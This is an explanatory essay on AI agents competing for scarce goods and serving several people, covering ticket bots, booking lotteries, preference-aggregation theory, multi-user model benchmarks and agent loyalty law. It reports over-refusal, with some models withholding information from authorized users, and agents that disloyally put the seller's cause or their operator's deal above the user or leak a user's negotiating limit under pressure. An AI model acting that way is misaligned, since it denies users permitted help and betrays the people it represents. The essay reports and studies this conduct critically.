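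Before tickets went on sale for the singer Raye's October 23 concert at London's Royal Albert Hall, the presale attracted 1.8 million sign-ups for about 5,000 tickets. Raye complained on X of hundreds of thousands of fake registrations (Viply, *RAYE macht Ticket-Bots für Ansturm auf exklusives London-Konzert verantwortlich*, 2026). Raye abandoned the original presale process (IBTimes UK, *RAYE Changes Ticket Pre-Sale After 'AI Bots' and Scalpers Flood Sign-Ups*, 2026), and staff would instead check the list by hand (kmfm, *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts*).

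Raye blamed ticket scalpers using AI bots. But Hypebot's account of the three cases gives no evidence that AI agents were involved, and ordinary scripts can join queues and fill in forms. The claims about bots come from the artists' teams and a ticket seller, Gigantic. Gigantic described what it had detected, but only the team's statement supports the claim that bots made up most of Brooks's queue. Some of the 90,000 were surely fans, since two earlier shows had left people without tickets.

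### Booking by lottery

Scalpers also sell free appointments. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*, found black markets for these in many parts of the world, including for visa interviews and passport renewals. Appointments are usually in a person's name, but in a first-come, first-served system a scalper can still resell one by holding the slot under an invented name until a customer pays, then releasing it and immediately booking it again for the customer.

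The paper proposes a *batch system* instead. The office collects applications over a set period, such as a day, then allocates the available slots at random. If someone cancels, the slot goes into the next draw. A scalper can still release a slot but can no longer make sure the paying customer gets it.

Suppose 30 people want 10 visa appointments, and each person values one at $90. Under first come, first served, a scalper who holds all 10 can charge close to $90 for each, because customers have no other way to get one. In a batch system, the same 30 people enter a draw, and each has a one-in-three chance for free. If the scalper releases one extra slot into the draw, each person's chance rises from 10/30 to 11/30. That increase is worth $3 to a customer, but hardly anyone would pay the scalper for it because the other 29 applicants would get the same increase for free.

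Hakimov and colleagues then tested both systems in laboratory experiments in which participants could act as scalpers. Under first come, first served, scalpers booked and sold slots at a profit when demand was high enough. As the theory predicted, they were not active in the batch system. When demand is low, scalpers have little to sell under either system because people can easily book for themselves.

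The batch system removes the profit from scalping, but it wouldn't stop someone from filling the draw with false names out of malice. Applicants also have to wait for the result, and a random draw can give a slot to someone with a minor errand before someone whose visa expires tomorrow. An office would probably need to keep some appointments outside the draw for urgent cases.

Concert tickets are harder to protect because a winner can usually pass them on. A draw removes the advantage of speed, but touts can still gain by entering many times and reselling the tickets they win. Suppose touts had made 500,000 of Raye's 1.8 million sign-ups, and the organizers had drawn 5,000 winners from the full list, with one ticket each. The touts would have won about 1,390 tickets on average. A fan's chance would have been 1 in 360, compared with 1 in 260 without them. To get the full benefit of the batch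 system, a concert organizer would have to put a name on each ticket, check it at the door and send returned tickets to another draw. This would also prevent useful resale, in which a fan who values a ticket at $80 sells it to one who values it at $150.

### Two tickets for one user

Unlike a scalper's bot, a personal agent that buys two tickets for its user and a friend uses one real person's account, stays within the ticket limit and buys seats that people intend to use. Its user also has no reason to buy hundreds of tickets. But if the agent is faster than fans who buy by hand, it still takes seats from them.

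Suppose each fan in the earlier example wants one ticket, and 50 of the 200 fans, 25 from each group, have a fast agent. Their agents get 50 tickets immediately. The other 150 fans compete for the remaining 50 tickets, so their chance of getting one falls from a half to a third.

| | Average surplus in a random draw | Average surplus when 50 fans have agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fan with an agent | $32.50 | $65.00 |
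| Fan without one | $32.50 | $21.67 |

Before subtracting what the agents cost, the fans' total surplus is still $6,500, compared with $1,000 when scalpers take everything. The agents have only moved surplus from some fans to others. They don't add the $3,500 in value that resale did, because having an agent is unrelated to how much someone wants to go. If all 200 fans get equally fast agents, everyone again has an equal chance, as in the earlier game with one clinic appointment.

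The two kinds of bot can become harder to distinguish. A user might buy two tickets and let the agent sell them if the resale price gets high enough. Each user would still be within the limit, but thousands of them could together take as many tickets from fans as a broker does. Elite allegedly bought its tickets through hundreds of people, although in that case one company chose the events, paid for the tickets and controlled the accounts.

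The BOTS Act restricts how someone gets a ticket, regardless of whether they plan to use it. An agent that buys two tickets through its user's account, without bypassing any protection, would seem to comply. If it bypasses a check that the seller uses to protect the order of the queue, it could break the law even for two tickets, because the Act sets no minimum number. Elite's owners couldn't use such an agent at all, because their settlement covers automated software at any point in a purchase. Everyone else also has to follow the seller's rules, and some sellers ban shopping agents altogether.

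A lottery with one verified entry per person would remove the agent's speed advantage while still letting it fill in the form. But it would also make entering almost effortless, which could attract people who hardly care about the concert. Suppose another 200 people value a ticket at $60 and would never have spent an evening trying to buy one. If agents enter all of them, they win half of the 100 tickets, and the original two groups win 25 each. Total value drops from $11,500 to $8,750, and the ticket holders' combined surplus drops from $6,500 to $3,750, even though every entrant is a real person and nobody resells a ticket.

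## One assistant serving several people

A lottery gives everyone the same chance regardless of how much each person wants to win. An assistant that worked for all of them could try to find out how much each person wants it. If the manager's whole team shared the scheduling assistant, for example, it would consider the colleagues' meetings as well as the manager's. In the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, a coordinator like this usually got more out of a shared resource than separate agents did. But it has to learn what people want when they may have reasons to mislead it, and decide between them when their wishes conflict.

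### Learning from more than one person

Researchers often describe a helpful assistant as playing an *assistance game* with a person whose goal it doesn't know at first. Both get the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The assistant therefore benefits from watching what the person does, and the person benefits from showing clearly what they want.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to an assistant with several principals. The assistant maximizes a *welfare function*, a rule that combines the principals' gains and losses into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest such rule adds up everyone's rewards. But each person still cares only about their own reward, so they no longer share the assistant's objective and may gain by misleading it.

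The main example resembles a slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays each person a fixed amount, and each person's payoffs across all the arms add up to 1. People know their own payoffs and take turns pulling arms. The assistant sees which arm each person pulls but not what they get. Then it takes over and tries to pick the arm with the highest total payoff for the group.

This is hard even if everyone is honest, as Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show with an example in a sequel also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

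| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's payoff | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person's payoff | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Arm 2 is best for the group, but neither person ever pulls it, because each has a different favorite. An assistant with one principal only needs to find that person's favorite arm, but an assistant with two also needs to know how much each person likes the other arms.

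### Why people exaggerate

Suppose an assistant sets the office temperature to the average of two people's requests. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so honest requests produce 22. If the second person asks for 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what they want. The first can respond by asking for 12, which lowers the average to 20. Before long, the assistant can learn little from either request about what temperature that person wants.

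A common method of learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. It fits a single set of preferences to everyone's pooled behavior, so a person can shift the result by acting as if they liked something more than they do. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues found that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. They give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters trained it in less than 24 hours to mix racist comments into its conversation, partly by sending it extreme messages.

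A different rule can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate. If three people want 20, 22 and 24 degrees, the assistant could choose the middle request instead of the average. The person who wants 24 then gains nothing by asking for 30, because 22 is still in the middle. This works because everyone prefers temperatures closer to their ideal.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no such solution exists in general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences about them, every rule either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards someone for misstating their preferences. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. The assistant could draw a name at random and do what that person wants, which would give nobody a reason to lie. But with the payoffs in the table, it would never choose Arm 2. The only other rules that never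 reward lying are those that let one fixed person decide and those limited to two outcomes.

Payments like those in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction are another solution, because they remove the incentive to exaggerate when people simply want the most value for their money. But few offices would want to charge people for adjusting the thermostat, and Fickinger and colleagues looked for a solution without money.

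### Making people earn part of the reward

Their solution relies on people in the slot-machine game keeping what they win while the assistant is watching. Anyone who pulls a worse arm to mislead it can therefore expect to win less on that pull.

Suppose three people pull one arm each, and the assistant then picks the arm with the most pulls, breaking ties at random. The third person values arms A, B and C at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and expects the other two to pull A and B.

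| Third person pulls | Own payoff | Expected payoff from the assistant's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the honest choice | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B, to break the tie | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In an ordinary vote, only the assistant's choice would matter, and this person would do better by pretending to prefer B. When their own choice counts equally, they do better by being honest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues considered all possible payoffs that add up to 1 and calculated the share for which lying can help someone in this voting system. That share fell from one third to one ninth when people also received the payoff from their own choice.

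More turns strengthen the effect. The third person loses at least 0.1 with each misleading pull, and the assistant's single choice is worth at most 0.5 to them. More than five misleading pulls would therefore lose them more than they could gain, however many turns there are. With 100 turns, at least 95 would be honest.

The same calculation is less encouraging for an assistant that learns briefly and then acts for years, because a person who successfully misleads it keeps benefiting. In the researchers' simulated grid, a strategic person had a reason to be honest only when they gave their own demonstration about 100 times as much weight as the assistant's later behavior. An office assistant might do better to keep learning from actions that require people to give something up. For example, it could give more weight to how long colleagues stay in the rooms they reserve than to how urgently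 they ask for them. Someone could still sit through pointless meetings to get more rooms, but they would lose that time.

Honest choices still reveal only people's favorites, so the assistant may never learn that Arm 2 is a good compromise. In another version of the game, the assistant carries out a person's choice of a given arm only the first time they make it. People who prefer earlier rewards then choose the arms in order from best to worst, which reveals their full ranking. The assistant still doesn't learn how much more they value one arm than another. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the total it achieves on average by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of arms.

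### Three ways to combine gains

An assistant that knew everyone's preferences exactly would still need a rule for combining them. Suppose it can schedule two colleagues' week in three ways.

| Plan | First colleague's gain | Second colleague's gain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Maximizing the sum selects plan A, which gives the second colleague nothing. Maximizing the minimum selects C because only the smallest gain counts, so it would still select C if plan B gave the first colleague 600. Maximizing the product selects B, because it rules out any plan that leaves someone with nothing but allows some inequality in return for a larger gain.

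These choices also depend on how the assistant measures gains. If it scored the second colleague's gains in units one third the size, they would be 0, 9 and 12. C would then have the highest sum and B the highest minimum, although nothing had changed for either colleague. B would still have the highest product, but the product depends on what counts as zero. If the assistant added 10 to each of the second colleague's original scores, A would have the highest product, while the option with the highest sum wouldn't change.

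*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the rules an assistant can use to combine people's preferences depend on which comparisons between those people make sense. If the assistant knows only how each person ranks the options and cannot compare their gains, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow applies. It shows that with three or more options, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without being influenced by a third, and avoid making one person a dictator.

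### Harsanyi's case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum. In the form that philosophers now usually discuss, the theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects follow expected utility theory. This means that numbers, called utilities, can represent how good each outcome is for the person, and that they prefer whichever prospect has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
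- The overall ranking of prospects, here the assistant's, follows the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Adapted to the office, the proof compares two gambles. Ann and Bob each want a room. In the first gamble, a coin toss determines whether both of them get one or neither does. In the second, it determines which of them gets one. Each person has a 50 percent chance of a room in either gamble, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto principle, the gambles are also equally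 good overall.

If the value of neither getting a room is zero, half the value of both getting one must equal half the value of Ann alone getting one plus half the value of Bob alone getting one, so the value of both is the sum of the two separate values. When a choice affects only Ann, the overall ranking must agree with hers, so her part of the sum is her own utility multiplied by some weight. The same is true of Bob.

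The minimum of their gains fails this test. If a room is worth 1 to each of them, the smaller gain averages 0.5 in the first gamble and 0 in the second. An assistant maximizing that average would therefore prefer the first gamble, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. The product of their gains has the same averages, so it fails too.

### The missing weights

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi did not identify the weights. An assistant can therefore satisfy his premises and still choose any plan in the three-plan example. If the first colleague's weight is 1, the weighted sum is highest for A when the second colleague's weight is below 1.33, for B when it is between 1.33 and 2, and for C when it is above 2.

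One solution is to scale everyone's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then add them up with equal weights. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) calls this relative utilitarianism. The slot-machine game does something similar by making each person's payoffs add up to 1. Scaling utilities stops people from gaining influence just by claiming to care more. But it gives a colleague who would slightly prefer a window as much weight as one who can't use a room up a flight of stairs. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) offers another way to derive unique weights from preferences alone.

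Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This leads to equal weights on a common scale, but the assistant then has to compare one person's well-being with another's. A record of people's choices doesn't provide that comparison.

### Objections to the theorem

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. They represent preferences between risks, and someone who is cautious about risk may have a utility equal to, say, the square root of their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have only 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Adding utilities would therefore favor the worse off, which isn't what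 utilitarians mean by maximizing total well-being.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one. If so, there was no earlier scale that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still find the theorem important, because it links risk to inequality. If it is right to be cautious with one person's well-being, it is also right to give priority to people who have less.

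Another objection is that the weighted sum ignores fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob equally want the only free room. The sum is the same whether the assistant gives the room to Ann outright or tosses a coin, yet the coin toss seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case against the second premise. A defender of Harsanyi can count being denied a chance as a separate loss to Bob, but then the assistant has to know how much he minds it.

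The Pareto principle can also fail when people agree for incompatible reasons. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes but not about matters of fact. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the principle matter little, because the overall ranking still comes close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief matter much more. Mongin and Pivato explain that when two people have different tastes and assign different probabilities to events, in general no overall ranking can satisfy all the premises.

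### Principals who make different predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call a shared assistant's policy *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. They proved that such a policy generally can't keep the principals' weights fixed. It has to multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the assistant has since observed.

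Suppose two people organizing an outdoor event share an assistant and start with equal weights. The first puts the chance of rain at 80 percent and the second at 20 percent. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.2 and 0.8. After two rainy days with the same forecasts, they would be about 0.94 and 0.06.

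This can change what the assistant does. If the organizers faced the same three plans as the two colleagues, an assistant using the weighted sum would pick A after one rainy day, giving the first organizer 10 and the second nothing. After one dry day it would pick C, giving them 4 each.

Both organizers may welcome the rule because each expects to gain influence. Each believes they have an 80 percent chance of ending up with a weight of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of 0.2, which gives an expected weight of 0.68. Their expected weights add up to 1.36, although the actual weights can only add up to 1.

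Critch and Russell illustrate the attraction with a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If their robot gives all of it to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each 20. A robot with fixed equal weights would always split the cake, because two shares worth 20 add up to more than 30. If the principals share beliefs, their weights never change, and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct again.

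### Is the shift in weights fair?

The main argument for the rule is consent. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split, so overruling them would deny them something they both want. The rule also makes sharing an assistant more attractive, which Critch and Russell consider important. They suggest that a team might share office software, or a family its domestic robots, if the terms were good enough. Critch mainly wanted to make countries more willing to share powerful AI systems instead of racing to build their own.

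But Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because they disagree, and they can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the cake's color, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30 instead of 40. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from an even split.

Being right about the weather also doesn't make someone's interests more important. In an office, the rule would reward people who already know how the place works. A new employee who misjudges which weeks are busy would get less weight in room decisions, and might have almost none after several mistakes.

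The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, whereas many colleagues would change their minds after talking. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the loser must still be willing to keep the agreement after the bet is settled.

An assistant could instead trust the better forecaster more about the weather while giving both organizers' interests equal weight. Before the event, each organizer might have preferred to bet influence on their own forecast. But for a team that never agreed to such a bet, this approach seems the better default, because nobody loses influence by making a wrong prediction.

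### Tests of language models with several users

Current language models mostly learn from conversations with one user. When several people write to the same assistant, the software usually puts their messages into a single user turn, with labels showing who wrote what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 models handle this.

In the first task, the model had to follow instructions from users with different levels of authority. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. In the second, it had to share restricted information only with authorized users. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited all required attendees. These are the scores, out of 100, for four of the stronger models.

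| Model | Picking the right instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping information from unauthorized users | Giving it to authorized users | Finding a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

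Conflicts between users made the models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 percent of its instructions correctly when requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. The models also became worse at keeping secrets as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed information to unauthorized users, but it also failed to give authorized users what they asked for about 40 percent of the time. Further tests suggest that such refusals are partly a reaction to the other users. The older GPT-5.2 served authorized users 99.5 percent of the time when they were alone with it, but only 60.3 percent when other people were also making requests, including some who were seeking information without permission. One user's suspicious behavior can therefore make a shared assistant less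 useful to another, which is an externality within the group.

Scheduling was the hardest task. The researchers reran the meetings with one organizer answering for everyone, using the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models they tested this way, so keeping track of several people was harder than finding a free slot. Larger groups also did worse. In one failure, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 just after a required participant said he couldn't make it.

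The exact meeting scores depend on how well the simulated participants behave. When a weaker model played them, success fell by 3 to 28 points. The tests also supply the rules for resolving conflicts, so they measure whether a model can follow a rule for several users, but not whether it would choose a good one.

In the first task, the person with more authority always wins a conflict. An office assistant with this rule would give the manager any room that a colleague also wanted, much as the manager's personal assistant did, even though it now served all of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power, and they recommend that users be able to contest an assistant's decisions. Changing the stated rule may not be enough. When the prompt gave junior employees the most authority because they owned the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's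 accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to job titles.

### People outside the group

A shared assistant still ignores anyone who isn't one of its principals. Suppose the team on the next floor uses the same meeting rooms. Plan B gives the two colleagues 6 and 3, so its sum, product and minimum are the same whether the other team loses none of its meetings or all of them. Critch and Russell's policy is Pareto-optimal only for the principals, so it can also leave everyone else worse off. The shared assistant might take more rooms from the other team than the manager's assistant did, because it has more people's meetings to arrange.

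An assistant serving several people also has no good way to learn what outsiders want. The slot-machine assistant learns from the arms people pull, so it learns nothing from a bystander who pulls none. Harsanyi's sum requires each person's preferences between risky options, and Critch and Russell's rule also requires each person's predictions. A diner who finds every table taken may not know that an assistant was involved, and the assistant has no record that the diner wanted a table.

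The office could also make the other team's members principals. That might work in a building where everyone is known, but nobody can list all the people who might want a table on Friday. Each new principal also adds possible conflicts, private information to protect and another person who may exaggerate.

An assistant that treated everyone as a principal would also represent its user poorly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses agents that phone companies on a user's behalf to negotiate a bill or cancel a subscription. The person who answers may pressure or flatter the agent into revealing information or making concessions that the user never authorized. A developer could keep the agent loyal and add a separate term for harm to bystanders, but that term would have to work without information about what the bystanders want.

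## Loyalty to the user and weight for bystanders

A developer who wants to protect bystanders could add their empowerment to the assistant's objective. The assistant can estimate how much influence a bystander has without knowing what that person wants. It would then maximize

user's empowerment + λ × bystander's empowerment

The weight λ is the number of bits of the user's empowerment that the assistant would give up to keep the bystander from losing one bit. At λ = 0, the assistant ignores the bystander. At λ = 1, it counts both people equally.

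### A test with equal weights

Yang and colleagues tested λ = 1, which they call joint empowerment. Van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues had proposed it in 2020 to improve coordination among agents on cooperative tasks. Yang and colleagues used the 110 variations of the hand-designed room. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 percent of those 106 variations, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, with an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. In the other 48 percent, it made no significant difference (p = 0.10).

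Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower when the assistant also gave weight to the bystander than when it served only the user, and the bystander's reward was significantly higher. Yang and colleagues don't give the size of either change, so the bystander may have gained more than the user lost, or less. In one layout that they show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random, so the user there lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

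All the variations share the same walls and narrow hallway, where two people easily get in each other's way. In a roomier building, considering the bystander might hinder the user less. The three-step horizon may also explain why nothing changed in some layouts, because the assistant gets no credit for keeping a route open if the blockage is more than three steps from the bystander.

### Choosing the weight

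Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. The choice matters less in some situations than in others, as these invented figures show.

| Assistant's action | User's gain (bits) | Bystander's gain (bits) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box into the bystander's way | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
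| Step aside | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clear a path for both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.10 |

Any weight between 0.13 and 0.5 makes the assistant step aside. Compared with pushing the box, the user loses 0.2 bits and the bystander keeps 1.5 more. Raising the weight to 1 takes another 0.3 bits from the user and gives the bystander only 0.6 more. A modest weight therefore protects the bystander here at little loss to the user. In the hallway that Yang and colleagues examined, the user would have lost nothing, because stepping aside gave the user as much space as pushing the box. In principle, any weight above zero would have been enough there, although a very small one might have too little influence during training to change what the assistant learns. The experiment compared only weights of 0 and 1, so it provides little evidence about how much the user loses under a modest weight.

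Equal weights also don't guarantee equal treatment. In caregiving, for example, the user may barely be able to move. A visitor who can walk anywhere has many more options to gain, so an assistant that counts both equally might raise its score more easily by helping the visitor. Empowerment gives people with few options some protection because it is logarithmic. A colleague who goes from two available rooms to one loses one bit, the same as someone who goes from 64 to 32.

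A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose one plan gives the user 10 and the bystander 0, a second gives the user 0 and the bystander 10, and a third gives each of them 4. No weight makes the assistant choose the third plan, since one of the other two always has a higher score. A developer could instead tell the assistant to do the best it can for the user while leaving the bystander with at least 4. Somebody then has to decide what the bystander is entitled to, the same difficulty as in choosing a reference policy.

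### Twenty colleagues instead of one

If the manager has 20 colleagues and each has a weight of 0.2, their combined weight is four times the manager's. The assistant would then give up one bit of the manager's empowerment if each colleague gained slightly more than a quarter of a bit, and the manager might reasonably question its loyalty.

Averaging the colleagues' empowerment avoids this, but it reduces each colleague's weight to 0.01. Taking two bits from one of them then lowers the score by only 0.02, so the assistant would do it for almost any benefit to the manager.

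It would probably be better to count only the losses the assistant causes relative to a reference policy. A colleague whom the assistant doesn't affect would then have no influence on its choices, and the assistant would have no reason to spend the manager's time on favors for strangers. But it would still have to estimate each person's losses, and Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant can know what actions every bystander could take. Identifying those actions may be manageable on an office calendar, where people can book, move or cancel a meeting, but hardly on a busy street.

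### What side-effect penalties leave out

Earlier research on side effects also penalizes an agent for removing options, but usually measures the loss by what the agent itself can still do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state of its environment with how easily it could have done so under a baseline, such as having done nothing. It averages the reductions in reachability over all states, counting improvements as zero, and subtracts a multiple of that average from the agent's reward.

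Suppose a state's score is 0.95 raised to the number of steps needed to reach it, so a state four steps away scores 0.81. If the assistant pushes a box into a doorway and would need two extra steps to pull it out again, its score for a state beyond the door falls from 0.81 to 0.74. For a bystander who can't move the box, the score falls from 0.81 to zero. The penalty is small because it is based on the assistant's score, and the assistant can move the box.

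Attainable utility preservation has a similar gap. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which a developer can even generate at random, and penalizes an action according to how much it raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer achieve goals that require the vase. When the manager's assistant reserves a room, its own ability to achieve other goals hardly changes because it can cancel whenever it likes, so the penalty is small even though the colleagues can't cancel the reservation.

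The method does penalize some harm to other people, because it also penalizes gains in the assistant's own power. If freezing a bystander would make the assistant's extra goals much easier to achieve, the method would penalize doing so. But it could equally penalize acquiring a useful ability that harms nobody. Yang and colleagues object that neither method accounts for the choices a bystander makes.

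*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this more directly. Its agent considers the position it leaves others in when it finishes its task. The agent starts with a probability distribution over what they might want and how well they could get it from that position. It then multiplies the expected value by a weight and adds the result to its own reward.

For example, a manager's meeting is worth 12 points in the large room and 10 in the small one. A colleague has a 70 percent chance of needing the large room and a 30 percent chance of needing the small one, and gets 10 points if the needed room is free. The colleague's expected value is 3 if the assistant books the large room for the manager and 7 if it books the small one. Booking the small room loses the manager 2 points and gains the colleague 4, so the assistant does this if it gives the colleague's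 points more than half the weight of the manager's.

This accounts for which room the colleague is likely to need, which empowerment can't do. But the assistant needs a fair idea of other people's plans and abilities, and may have to learn things about them that they would rather keep private. If its estimates are wrong, it may protect options that nobody wants. The basic method also suits people who take turns better than people who share a space at the same time, because it is based on what the agent leaves behind and so doesn't count the loss to a colleague who needed the room during the meeting.

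### A measure of everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) go further and give the user no special position. Their AI system scores each person's power to achieve a range of goals, then combines the scores so that a loss counts more the less power a person has.

With one simple choice of settings, the overall score for two people with power X and Y is −(1/X + 1/Y).

| | User's power | Bystander's power | Sum | Overall score |
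|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.00 |
| Help at the bystander's expense | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1.25 |
| Help without harm | 3 | 2 | 5 | −0.83 |

A plain sum gives both kinds of help the same total, but an assistant using this score would reject the harmful one. No gain for the user could make up for the bystander's fall from 2 to 1, because the bystander's part of the score alone would then be −1.

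The same feature makes the measure a strange objective for a personal assistant. Someone with a power of 0.1 contributes −10 to the score, so a manager's assistant that took the objective literally would leave the calendar alone and look for the least powerful person it could help. Heitzig and Potham, writing about a general AI system, tentatively suggest that pursuing human power in this way, without always seeking the highest score, would be safer than pursuing people's interests directly. For an assistant with one user, their measure makes more sense as a check on harmful plans than as the main goal.

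### Should an assistant be loyal?

All of these methods assume that an assistant should sometimes give up a benefit to its user for someone else's sake. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, start from the opposite assumption. The law of agency governs people who act for someone else, called the principal. It gives an agent a duty of loyalty, which means that everything the agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. They conclude that developers should train AI agents in "loyalty to the principal, except when the actions violate the law".

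In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values in the agent's training. The user gets a phonograph within budget and might never know that a cheaper one was available. Riedl and Desai regard this as disloyal, however good the cause.

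Probably the best argument for strict loyalty is that if an assistant may spend its user's money on other people's interests, the user can no longer tell whether it is being considerate or working for someone else. In another of their cases, an agent passes up an offer of $425 for one of $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. From the outside, it behaves the same way as the agent in the example above. A rule against spending the user's money on other people's interests is much easier to check.

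Concern for the other side can also be exploited. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi describe an agent selling a used car for an owner who won't go below $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems motivated to sell. Li and Shi blame the habit of helping whoever is in the conversation, which is useful in a chatbot but harmful when an agent represents someone. Li is at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for phone disputes.

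An agent's sympathy for the other party can lose its user money. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents in 1,435 negotiation scenarios, including refunds, deposits and private sales. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70 percent of the available surplus for its user. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, this dropped to zero, because the simulated counterparty offered exactly that amount and wouldn't change its offer. Liu made this counterparty harsher than most language models are. Still, 48 percent of the agreements reached by 17 open-weight models breached at least one duty to the user, so too little loyalty was a more pressing problem for those agents than too much.

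*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind report, treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. In this view, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favors one of them over another, for example by helping its user at society's expense.

The best argument for giving weight to bystanders is that they never agreed to anything. The user chose the assistant and can give it instructions, and the developer earns money from it. A colleague who can't find a room didn't choose the assistant and doesn't profit from it. That colleague may also have no legal remedy, since reserving a free room is legal. Society could rely on the law to restrain human agents partly because other things restrained them too. A human secretary who reserved every room would have to face the colleagues at lunch. Riedl and Desai also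 note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software can't.

Agency law protects some third parties, mostly those who do business with an agent. If an agent conceals that it is acting for someone, the other side can hold the agent itself to the contract. If the agent exceeds its authority and causes the other side a loss, the other side can sue it. Riedl and Desai apply this to restaurants, which may want to turn away bots that resell tables but accept an agent that discloses which customer it represents. These rules help the restaurant, but not the next diner who finds the table gone, because that diner isn't a party to the deal.

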